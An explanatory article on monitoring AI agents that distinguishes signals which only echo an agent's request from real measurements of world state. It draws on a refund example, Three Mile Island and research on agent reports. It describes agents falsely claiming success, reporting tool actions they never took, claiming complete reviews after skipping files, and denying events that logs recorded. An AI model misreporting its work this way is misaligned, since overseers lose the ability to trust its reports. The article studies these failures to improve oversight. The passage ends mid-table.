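# World-state measurements and echoes of the agent's request in AI agent monitoring

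## What a monitor of an AI agent sees

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads what they return. The tools may send an email, edit a file, query a database or make a payment. Monitoring means following an agent's work closely enough to catch its failures and misconduct. The monitor may be a person reading records, a program that raises alarms, or another model that grades the agent's work.

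A monitor seldom sees an agent's actions directly. It relies on signals such as the agent's own report, the values that tools return, replies from outside services, and logs. Some of these signals are measurements, which vary with the state of the world even when the agent's request stays the same. Others are echoes, which only repeat the request and so look the same whether or not the action took effect. An operator who mistakes an echo for a measurement can have a dashboard that lists work as completed, with no way to tell from it that some of the work never happened.

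### The loop and its records

The model at the centre of an agent produces only text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Other code then runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation. That code usually belongs to the developer, although Anthropic's servers run some tools. The harness is the program that executes the model's tool calls and passes back the results.

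*Execute shell commands*, from the documentation for Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, gives a simple example of the loop. A user asks the agent to run a project's tests and fix any failures. The agent calls the test command and the user approves it. If a test fails, the agent reads the error output, opens the failing test, edits the code and runs the tests again. The second run checks the edited code. Coding agents can get such checks easily, but in many other jobs an engineer has to build them.

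The transcript is the record of the model's messages, its tool calls and the values those calls return. In its engineering guidance on testing agents, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which it defines as "the final state in the environment at the end of the trial". In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Outside a test, the broader term is world state, which means the condition of the system that the action should change.

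### A refund, step by step

An invented example shows where each record comes from. An online shop runs a support agent with a tool called `issue_refund`. A customer asks for a refund on order 8841, which cost $120, and the shop's policy allows it. The relevant world state is the ledger of the payment processor, the outside company that moves the shop's money.

1. The model writes a tool call containing the name `issue_refund`, the order number and the amount. This is the request, and the model is its only author. In Anthropic's interface the call also carries a unique identifier, which, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, serves to match the result to the call later.

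2. The harness reads the call and sends it over the network to the processor. It also writes a line in its own log with the time, the tool and the arguments. Apart from the time, everything in that line comes from the model's call.

3. A server at the processor checks that the request is well formed and comes from a known account, accepts it, and perhaps places it in a queue. The server writes this to its own log, which the shop normally cannot see.

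4. The ledger changes or does not. If the refund goes through, the processor's system adds an entry for $120 against order 8841. If the shop's balance is too low, or the queued job crashes, there is no entry.

5. A reply returns. The server writes it (a success code, say, and the word "accepted") and the harness copies it into the transcript. A reply of this sort is an acknowledgement: it confirms that the server received or accepted the request, and it may come before the effect or without it.

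6. The model reads the reply and writes its report, telling the customer that her $120 is on its way. Its materials are its own request and the server's reply.

7. A dashboard counts a success. A monitoring program, which the shop's engineers wrote, scans the harness's log for refund calls that came back without an error and adds one to "refunds completed".

The shop now has a tool call, a log line, a reply, a report and a dashboard count, all consistent with one another. The figure of $120 may appear in four of them, but this agreement may not corroborate the figure. The model introduced it once, when it wrote the call, and every later appearance may be a copy. The identifier matches the reply to the call but doesn't link either one to an entry in the ledger.

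### The route out and the route back

The agent's action affects the world through one route, and the reply comes back through another. The effect route runs from the tool call through the harness and the processor's server to the ledger. The reply route starts at whichever component writes the reply and runs back through the harness into the transcript, then to the agent's report and the dashboard.

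The design of the payment processor's server determines whether its reply to an agent's refund request reflects the ledger. If the server waits for the ledger to change and then includes the new entry in its reply, the reply is evidence of the refund. If the server replies as soon as the request enters the queue, the reply would be the same whether or not the refund later went through.

When an agent uses Gemini CLI's shell tool to start a command in the background, the tool returns immediately while the process keeps running, according to Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*. The returned values include the new process's ID, which is evidence that something started but cannot show whether a web server launched this way is still running a minute later.

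The routes can also fail separately. Suppose the server accepts the refund and the queued job then crashes. The customer reads that her money is coming and the dashboard adds a success, but the ledger has no entry. The agent's report is a false success, a claim of completion that the world state contradicts. A monitor that sees only the reply route counts one refund too many. Now suppose the ledger does change, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The harness logs a timeout and the agent tries again. Unless the processor recognises the duplicate, the shop pays two refunds, $240 in total, while the same monitor records one failed attempt and one refund.

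### The Gemini CLI incident of July 2025

Anuraag Gupta, a Gemini CLI user, says he lost his files after the agent acted on a folder that did not exist. He is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and called himself a "curious product manager", not a developer, according to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July 2025 and presents the events as Gupta's allegation.

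Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a new folder named "anuraag_xyz project". As WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells it, the agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. The `mkdir` command it ran to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed and issued the move commands. According to Gupta, Windows treats a move to a nonexistent destination as a rename, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the changes, but it was unable to.

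The explanation of how the files disappeared is open to doubt. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had worked out that part with AI's help. Several readers disputed it in the Hacker News discussion of his post, which the site frontpage reproduces. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name and stops with an error. Another pointed out that the overwriting should have left a file with the new folder's name, and that the command output showed none. Microsoft's reference page for the move command does not describe the renaming, and it lists a prompt before overwriting as the default, except inside a batch script. The files may have disappeared some other way. This affects the account of the damage more than that of the missing check, since Gupta's post describes an agent that never established that the destination existed.

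According to Gemini CLI's documentation from that month, the shell tool returned the command, the directory it ran in, its standard output and standard error, any error message, the exit code, the number of any signal that ended the command, and the IDs of any background processes. The command and directory only repeat what the agent sent or the tool's default. But the exit code comes from the process that did the work, and by convention zero means success and any other number means failure. The documentation told users to check standard error, the error message and the exit code to see whether a command had worked. A later edition of the page, *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, repeats this advice but no longer lists a separate error field among the returned values.

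It is less clear whether those fields held a warning on the day. WinBuzzer wrote that the agent failed to recognise that the operation was unsuccessful, so it may have overlooked an error message. In its closing message, the agent instead wrote that `mkdir` "likely failed silently", in which case the returned values may have shown no error. That message is weak evidence because the model produced it after the loss, when it had already failed to find the folder, and "likely" marks it as a guess.

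In either case, listing the parent directory after `mkdir` and before the first move would have exposed the failure, because the folder would have been missing from the list, whatever `mkdir` had returned. Gupta identifies the same gap, the lack of a "read-after-write" check.

But the agent's closing message also said that security constraints kept it from searching outside the project directory, and the new folder was meant to go in that directory's parent. One Hacker News reader wondered whether the same restriction had caused `mkdir` to fail. If the agent could not read the parent directory, it was sending files to a place it could not inspect. Even so, trying to list the directory would have produced an error, and that error would have been a good reason to leave the files where they were.

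The agent does seem to have looked at the folder the files came from. According to a reader who went through the published session, it noticed after the first move that the subfolders were still there and began moving them individually. This was a real measurement, but of the wrong folder, because the source folder is empty after a successful move and also after the files have overwritten one another somewhere else. Checking the destination would distinguish the two cases, and Gupta did that himself when he looked at his desktop after the moves had run.

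### Why the confusion survives

Creating a directory nearly always works, so an agent that assumes it worked without checking will usually be right and will save time. Refunds are similar. Suppose the shop's agent requests 1,000 refunds in a month and 990 of them reach the ledger. The dashboard shows 1,000 because it counts requests that came back without an error. To test the dashboard, an engineer picks twenty of these refunds at random and looks them up with the processor. About four times in five, all twenty will be there, and the engineer will reasonably conclude that the dashboard works.

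The dashboard would agree with the ledger in 99% of cases but miss all ten failures. A program that printed "success" after each request, without contacting the processor, would be just as accurate. When most actions succeed, a dashboard that repeats the agent's requests nearly always shows the same results as one that reads the actual outcomes, so people using it have little reason to check which kind they have. The ten customers whose money has not arrived will probably be the first to notice the failures.

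## How to test whether a signal depends on the state of the world

A signal is an echo rather than a measurement if it would have shown the same thing had the agent made the same request and the action failed. The shop's dashboard is an echo by this test, because it counts a refund as a success even if the processor accepted it and then lost it.

The comparison has to hold the request fixed, because echoes correlate with outcomes. Suppose the harness logs $120 for order 8841 and $45 for another order. Over a month, these figures will closely match the ledger's entries, since both come from the model's calls. But someone who knows that the agent asked for $120 learns nothing from the log line about whether the ledger has the entry.

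### The criterion in symbols

Let R be the request, S the resulting world state and Y the signal. Y is an echo if

P(Y | R, S) = P(Y | R)

for every request and every state that can follow it. The left side is the probability of a particular signal given both the request and the state, and the right side is its probability given the request alone. If the two are equal, the state makes no difference to the signal once the request is known. By Bayes' rule, the equation also works in the direction that a monitor cares about: P(S | R, Y) = P(S | R), so reading the signal leaves the chance that the refund went through exactly where it was.

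Information theory gives a single number for how far a signal departs from this. The conditional mutual information between Y and S, given R, is

I(Y; S | R) = Σ P(r, s, y) log₂ [ P(y | r, s) / P(y | r) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of request, state and signal. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. The number is zero exactly when Y is an echo. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about S that remains once R is known, and a signal that reaches this ceiling settles the question completely. Most real signals fall somewhere in between, so being a measurement is a matter of degree.

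The criterion works only on data that includes some failures. If every refund in the shop's records succeeded, S never varies, and the number is zero for every signal, even a perfect reading of the ledger. To classify signals from records, an engineer has to find some past failures or cause some on purpose.

A signal can also depend on the state indirectly. When the processor's servers are overloaded, refunds may fail more often and replies may arrive late, so a late reply is some evidence of a failed refund, even though nothing in it comes from the ledger. By the criterion, the delay is a weak measurement, but it will stop being one if refunds start to fail for a different reason, such as an empty balance.

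### Four cases

A simpler version of the test needs no probabilities. It crosses whether the agent requested the action with whether the action happened.

| | The ledger has a refund | The ledger has no refund |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent requested it** | Echo: refund. Measurement: refund. | Echo: refund. Measurement: none. |
| **The agent did not request it** | Echo: none. Measurement: refund. | Echo: none. Measurement: none. |

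An echo depends only on what the agent requested, whereas a measurement depends only on what happened. In a table with requests as rows and events as columns, an echo is therefore constant across each row and a measurement is constant down each column. The two differ only when the event doesn't match the request, which is rare in ordinary traffic.

A refund that nobody asked the agent for is worth testing. A member of staff might issue one by hand on the processor's website, or an agent with command-line access might contact the processor directly, without using `issue_refund`. A misconduct monitor needs to catch the second case, which a log of `issue_refund` calls would not show.

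Some signals fit neither pattern. Suppose the processor's server waits for the ledger to change before it replies. The reply measures whether a requested refund happened, since it differs between the two cells of the top row. But the server replies only to requests, so the reply cannot reveal the refund that a colleague made by hand. A status light that is always green looks the same in all four cells, so it records neither the request nor the event.

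An engineer can often fill in the table from the design alone, by identifying which component writes the signal and what that component can access. To confirm the table on a live pipeline, the engineer has to cause failures deliberately.

### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before anyone stopped the leak, and much of the core melted. Poor training, poor procedures and other confusing instruments contributed, but so did lights on the control panel that indicated the valve was closed.

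According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979), the signal for the lights came from a sensor that detected whether the solenoid was actuated, rather than from one that detected the valve's position. The solenoid is an electromagnet that opens the valve when powered. Cutting the power is the command to close it, so the panel showed the command sent to the valve.

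When the power went off, the valve should have closed, but it stayed open. The panel indicated "closed", just as it would have if the valve had closed. The opposite error was also possible, because a valve that jammed shut while its solenoid had power would have appeared open.

The President's Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the plant had added the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. However, the light still could not show when the valve stuck open after receiving the order to close.

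In ordinary use, nobody would have noticed that a light was only repeating the order to close the valve. From incomplete data, the NRC task force counted five failures to close, including the one at Three Mile Island, in about 230 actuations of relief valves in reactors of this general type. Such a light would have been right about 98% of the time.

An engineering standard, IEEE-279, already required inputs to reactor protection systems to come from direct measures of the relevant variable, as far as practical. The task force wanted the same for the operators, and recommended a "positive indication" in the control room from either a reliable detector of the valve's position or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe. Flow is sufficient because steam passes through the pipe only if the valve is open, regardless of the command sent to the valve.

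Acoustic sensors can detect flow through a valve. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, evaluated sensors that work much like microphones and attach to the outside of the valve or to nearby piping. Steam flowing through a valve is far louder than the background noise around a tightly shut one.

The recommendation on position indication became a requirement for all holders of operating licences and all applicants for them, according to the NRC's *Task II.D*, a page that records what became of the agency's plans for these valves. The NRC sent the requirements to both groups with a letter, *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980).

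Federal regulations contain a version of this requirement for other applicants. Section 50.34(f)(2)(xi) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires control rooms to show directly whether relief and safety valves are open or closed. It covers listed applications that were pending in February 1982 and, where technically relevant, later applications such as those for design certifications and combined licences.

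### A thousand refunds

An echo can be right 98% of the time just because most actions succeed, so such a figure means little. As an invented example, suppose the shop's agent requests 1,000 refunds and 50 of them fail. The shop has two signals for each refund, the processor's acknowledgement and a separate check of the ledger a short time later.

| Signal | 950 refunds that succeeded | 50 refunds that failed |
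|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement: "ok" | 950 | 45 |
| Acknowledgement: error | 0 | 5 |
| Ledger read: "present" | 941 | 1 |
| Ledger read: "absent" | 9 | 49 |

The acknowledgement agrees with the truth in 955 cases out of 1,000, or 95.5%. A program that always printed "ok" would score 95%.

An "ok" should offer little reassurance because it barely lowers the chance that a refund has failed. Before the reply arrives, that chance is 5%. Of the 995 "ok" replies, 45 are for failed refunds, so the chance of failure after an "ok" is 45/995, or 4.5%.

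The ledger read agrees with the truth in 990 cases, or 99%, which is only 3.5 percentage points better. But of the 942 refunds it reports as "present", only one failed, a failure rate of about 0.1%. The failure rate after an "ok" is more than forty times as high.

Mutual information gives a similar result. When 5% of refunds fail, the uncertainty about whether any one refund failed is 0.286 bits. The acknowledgement removes 0.022 bits of that uncertainty, about 8%, and the ledger read removes 0.239 bits, or 83%.

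The acknowledgement is not quite an echo, since it reported an error in five of the 50 failures. All five errors were real, so an alarm triggered by errors would never go off falsely in this example, but it would miss the other 45 failures.

Accuracy also depends on how often things go wrong. Suppose an outage makes half of all refunds fail, and the signals otherwise behave as before. The acknowledgement's accuracy falls to 55%, while the ledger read's stays at about 98.5%. Accuracy measured in a month with few failures would not predict the acknowledgement's drop.

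A more useful test compares how often a signal shows success after a real success with how often it does so after a failure. These rates are 100% and 90% for the acknowledgement, and 99% and 2% for the ledger read. For an exact echo, the two rates are equal. The rates do not depend on how many refunds fail, although they may change if refunds begin to fail in a new way. An auditor can estimate the second rate only from failed refunds.

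### Why a better model does not help

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) argues that there is a limit to how well an agent, or a model watching it, can work out from context which refunds failed, however capable the models are.

Suppose an agent requests a refund for order 8841 and the request times out. If the ledger recorded the refund and only the reply was lost, a retry may pay the customer twice. If the ledger never changed, the customer gets her money only if the agent retries. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, so it can't use the timeout to determine whether the ledger changed.

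Wang represents this with two histories, h and h′, that produce the same observation through the agent's interface. If no next action is safe in both, Wang calls the situation operational ambiguity. The model's choice can depend only on what it observes, so it must choose each action with the same probability in both histories. Let p be its probability of choosing an action that is safe in h, and q its probability of choosing one that is safe in h′. Since no action is safe in both, p + q cannot exceed 1. A model that acts safely 95% of the time in one history can therefore do so at most 5% of the time in the other.

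Wang accepts that a stronger model may use prior knowledge to estimate which history is more likely. If most timeouts at this processor follow a completed refund, an agent that never retries will usually be right. The dashboard scores well for the same reason, but assuming that every refund completed doesn't help the customers whose refunds failed.

Similarly, a model that monitors an agent by grading transcripts cannot distinguish a paid refund from a lost one if both leave identical transcripts, however carefully it reads them. It needs another input that differs between the two.

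Wang describes two ways an interface designer can address the ambiguity. The first is to provide evidence that distinguishes the histories, such as an authoritative status or a check of the resulting state. The second is to make the same next step safe in both histories. For example, the processor can attach a unique key to each refund and treat a second request with the same key as a repeat of the first, so that a retry never pays twice. This property, called idempotency, protects the customer and the shop, but a monitor cannot use it alone to determine whether the original request went through. Wang compares interfaces with and without these features in an experiment called AFT-Bench.

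The argument applies only when no action is safe in both histories. Reading the ledger is nearly always safe, so an agent with a tool for reading it can check before deciding whether to retry. Wang's point is about what the interface offers, and even a capable model still has to use it.

### Wrong, old and partial readings

A signal can be a real measurement and still mislead if it measures something other than the state that matters. The sensor at Three Mile Island measured whether the solenoid had power, so the panel would have shown if the order to close had failed to cut the power. The signal was an echo of that order only with respect to the valve. Whether a signal counts as an echo depends on which state S stands for.

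Local copies cause the same problem in software. Suppose the shop keeps its own orders database, and the harness marks an order "refunded" whenever the processor replies "ok". Querying that database after each refund doesn't verify the refund, though the engineer who adds the query may believe it does. The database only records the processor's reply, so it would read "refunded" for all 45 of the failures that came back as "ok". In the Gemini CLI incident, the agent likewise seems to have inspected a real folder, but it was the one the files had been moved out of.

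A reading can also be out of date. The operators at Three Mile Island had another clue, the temperature of the valve's discharge pipe, which does respond to escaping steam. But the NRC task force pointed out that the pipe cools slowly after a valve has operated, so a hot pipe could mean that the valve was still open or that it had opened briefly and closed again.

In the worked example, the ledger read returned 58 refunds as "absent", but nine of them had been paid. One plausible cause is that the read used a copy of the ledger that lags a little behind the original. An agent that retried all 58 would pay nine customers twice unless the processor recognised the duplicates. Waiting and reading again would be safer. A reading of "present" can also go stale, since the processor may reverse a refund an hour after the agent checks.

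Finally, a signal may cover only part of the state. The discharge pipes of several valves sometimes ran into a shared header, and the task force noted that one open valve could then raise the temperature reading for all of them. The reading showed that steam was escaping, but not from which valve. Similarly, a daily total of refunds can be correct even when one customer receives nothing and another receives double.

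A single reply can contain both measurements and echoes, so each field needs its own test. A server might check the ledger to confirm that a refund exists, which makes the existence field a measurement, but copy the amount from the agent's request, which makes the amount field an echo. If the agent requested $120 and the ledger shows $12, the reply will correctly report that a refund exists but wrongly give the amount as $120.

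It helps to first write down the postcondition, which is what must be true of the world if the action succeeded. In the refund example, it might be that when the day ends, the processor's ledger holds exactly one completed refund of $120 against order 8841, payable to the customer who placed it. This specifies the system, the time, the number of refunds, the amount and the recipient. A signal may depend on the state of the world for one of these and only echo the request for the others.

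## Judging an agent's own report, and the models that grade it

When the support agent tells a customer that her $120 is on its way, it has only its own context to go on: the customer's messages, its call to `issue_refund` and the processor's reply. The ledger can affect what the agent writes only by way of that reply. Let O be everything the agent read back after making the request, and Y its report. Then

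I(Y; S | R) ≤ I(O; S | R).

Summarising a set of observations can lose information about the world but can't add any, a result information theorists call the data-processing inequality. An agent's report is therefore never better evidence of a refund than the replies the agent read.

It can be much worse evidence. An agent's report can be false for three reasons, and different records expose them.

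| Error | In the refund example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports an action it never took | It announces a refund without having called `issue_refund` | The transcript, which contains no such call |
| The agent misreads a returned error | The processor replied "insufficient balance" and the agent announces a refund | The transcript, which contains the error |
| The agent faithfully repeats a false reply | The processor replied "ok" and then lost the job | The ledger |

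Comparing an agent's report with its transcript catches invented actions and misread errors, but misses every false tool reply that the agent repeats. These problems also need different repairs, because an invented action points to a fault in the model or the harness, while a repeated false reply comes from a fault in the tool.

### Actions that never happened

Agents sometimes report results from tools they never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counted such cases in runs of 13 models using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The counting rule missed roughly a third of the cases that judge models flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

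Much of this came from the harness, which let a model write an action and a final answer in one output and had a parser that gave the final answer priority. When a model wrote both, the episode ended before the action ran, and the answer gave a result that no tool had returned. Of 469 runs in which proprietary models made no tool call, 462 followed this pattern. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its native function-calling format. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents, but an engineer can check any harness for the same flaw.

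Newer models running in their makers' own harnesses also claim work they have not done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs: planning a software team's next sprint, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. They ran twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, 20 times on each job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three jobs, which left 1,140 runs. The files always fitted in the model's context window, and the prompts asked each agent to describe the scope of its review.

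The researchers measured coverage from the transcript alone. They counted a file as touched if a tool had returned at least one line found in no other file, so an agent could get credit for a long file after seeing a single line. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. In total, about 80% of the incomplete reviews misled the reader. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

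Each job also contained between one and four planted defects, which show how much the unread files mattered.

| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, but their readers knew it was incomplete. Those that claimed a complete review gave their readers no warning, and they missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

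In a further 1,200 runs on six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, agents that take on part of a job. Requiring them raised coverage, but when a review with subagents was still incomplete, it misled the reader in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The main agent relies partly on its subagents' reports, so it can pass on their false claims as well as make its own. Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 system card, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can relay such claims without verifying them.

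These rates do not describe ordinary work. The researchers designed the jobs to require thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly against Claude Opus. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 real coding sessions, reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. That figure is the share of all sessions with a severe case, whereas the 80% is a share of only the incomplete reviews of demanding material.

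OverclaimBench also concerns whether the agent opened a file, which can be determined from the transcript. A refund is harder to verify, because the transcript may show a correct call to `issue_refund` even though the customer was never paid.

### What a summary leaves out

An agent's summary may contain no false statements and still tell a reader very little. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their 355,942 tool calls in 5,851 coding sessions. The sessions came from real developers working in their own repositories. A language model split each final message into separate claims. The researchers then matched claims to calls by file name or command where they could, and used a model to judge the rest.

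On average, a report referred to 9.4% of a session's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Sparse reports were not a sign of trouble, since reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The reports also drifted toward the agent's plan. When an agent followed its stated plan, its report tended to match the log of calls. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The measure is coarse because a report of four claims provides little data. But a plan is made before the action, so a report becomes more of an echo when it follows the plan instead of the log.

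One of the study's checks failed. The adjudicator model also decided whether the log supported each claim, and a human coder judged 99 of those claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 56%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model found support for 67% of the claims and the human for 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the adjudicator's finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The one-in-eleven result still holds, because a lenient adjudicator would credit reports with too many actions rather than too few.

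In one hand-checked case of an unsupported claim, an agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed only text searches through the test files and no test run. In another, the agent reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, but the log ended with `git status`, which only displays the state of the local copy. A `git push` in the log would have made the claim more credible without proving it, because a log of calls shows only what the agent attempted.

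Agents can also deny in their reports things that did happen. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studies planted files that run in place of the software library an agent meant to load. The planted code ran in 62 trials, and the agents mentioned the security problem in 13 of their final reports. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, but independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The agents had not requested any of these executions. A monitor that learns of events only from agents' reports is weak when something happens that the agent did not request, such as a refund that nobody requested through `issue_refund`.

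### Unflagged failures and the wrong mailbox

Models seem rarely to misread errors outright, at least in the one controlled test of this. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) required a model to call a tool for an exact value, such as an account balance, but the tool always returned something unusable. Under the study's standard prompt, their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, never invented a value or a false excuse when the reply had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the value had been replaced by the word "REDACTED", the model invented a value or a false excuse 45.3% of the time.

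The model handled failures well when the tool flagged them, but often badly when it had to notice them itself. Instructing it to state "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. This worked because the tool's replies contained visible signs of failure. It would not help the shop's agent if the processor replied "ok" and then lost the refund, because that reply looks the same as one for a successful refund.

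An agent can also do one thing and report another. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, chat access and command lines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks in February trying to break them. One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash, then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it reset its email account instead. This wiped the mail setup on its own machine, and Ash claimed the secret was gone. Ash's owner then checked the mailbox on the mail provider's website, proton.me, and found the email still there.

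The reset did happen, and inspecting Ash's machine would have confirmed it. But the state that mattered was the mailbox on the provider's server, which the reset did not change. The reset also cut off Ash's access to that mailbox, so the agent could no longer check it in the usual way.

In another case, Ash agreed to remove researchers' names from its memory and said that "the record is gone". It had edited its memory files, but the conversation was still in the current session's context. The same agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept responding whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to ignore messages. It also reported "Setup Complete" for a file-monitoring job after starting two background scripts. The scripts had started, but the report didn't mention that they would never stop by themselves and would cost the server's owner money.

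Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and did not follow the safety advice for the software they used, so their cases show that such reports occur but not how often. They also occur in more routine work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". Each step had worked, but the agent had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request it was meant to update tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the person waiting for the update did not receive it.

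### When every run ends in "success"

A monitor often keeps only a report's verdict and ignores its wording. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests how reliable that verdict is. The author ran a browser agent 160 times, with two models and four tasks. After each run, a program compared the web page with a success condition that the author set beforehand and never showed to the agent. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent failed but reported success.

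| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a target number of elements | 18 | 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 | 19 |
| Delete down to one item | 12 | 2 |

That makes 91 false successes. In five other runs, the agent reached its step limit without giving a verdict. No agent reported a failure in any of the 160 runs, so a monitor waiting for one would have raised no alarm. Every verdict the agents gave was success, so the verdicts carried no information about the outcome.

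The result changed when the failure was easier to see. In a separate condition, the author cleared the browser's cookies halfway through a task and reloaded the page, which ended the session. Mistral Small then reported honestly in 18 of 20 runs, because the login page had come back and the agent noticed. Its report measured that failure, though it had been useless for the others. A report's usefulness depends on which failures occur, so an auditor who tests only with obvious ones will overestimate it.

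The wording of an agent's report can also be more informative than its verdict. In other runs, a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, logged in correctly and then clicked the "Logout" link. One of these runs ended with the claim "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." The link was there, but its presence meant that the agent was logged out. A monitor that recorded what the agent saw on the page, rather than what it concluded, could have caught the failure.

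The author acknowledges that one person wrote the harness, ran the tests and checked the results, and found five measurement errors along the way. The author also notes that the Llama model's failure rate on the login task was 38% overall but ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions, and that the model's host has since withdrawn it.

Some agents give much better verdicts. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents that control robots by writing code, and has them end each attempt by claiming success or failure. The agents can use camera images and contact sensors to judge the outcome. In three sets of 75 attempts, they claimed success in 98%, 97% and 88% of successful attempts and, by subtraction, in 15%, 34% and 27% of failed ones. If the claims had merely echoed the request, the two rates in each set would have been equal, so the claims are imperfect measurements of the outcome.

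Treating a missing report as a failure would be risky with some models, even though the agent made no claim in many of the failed attempts. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, InternVL3.5-38B achieved its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them. Other models reported success after making no progress. The study could not establish whether they had misjudged the scene or simply used the report to end the episode, in which case their "success" would be an echo.

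### Advani's study of false success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false successes in published runs from two benchmarks. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program compares the final state of the simulated system with the state the task required, so the grade does not depend on what the agent wrote. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed.

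Advani labeled each failed run by searching the agent's closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set contains claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "refund of $245". The second contains admissions of failure and handoffs to a person, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A run counted as a false success if the message matched only the first set, as an honest failure if it matched only the second, and as ambiguous if it matched both or neither. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

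| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. A customer who can see that the phone still has no signal might contradict an agent's false claim. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since only one domain works this way and it produced just 15 false successes. The share of failures that were false successes varied even more between models than between domains, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that the action must have worked, without checking that it had.

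The labels do not separate the three errors. They also depend on the outcome of the whole task, so an agent that issued a refund but did not cancel a second order could count as a false success even if its closing sentence about the refund was true.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents carry out errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, and a separate program tests whether the apps ended up in the right state. The published runs use four agent designs, and Advani counted the statuses each one wrote.

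| Agent design | "success" | "fail" | No status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `react` | 1,503 | 0 | 837 |
| `plan_exec` | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 |
| `full_code_refl` | 1,224 | 293 | 823 |
| `ipfuncall` | 790 | 161 | 219 |

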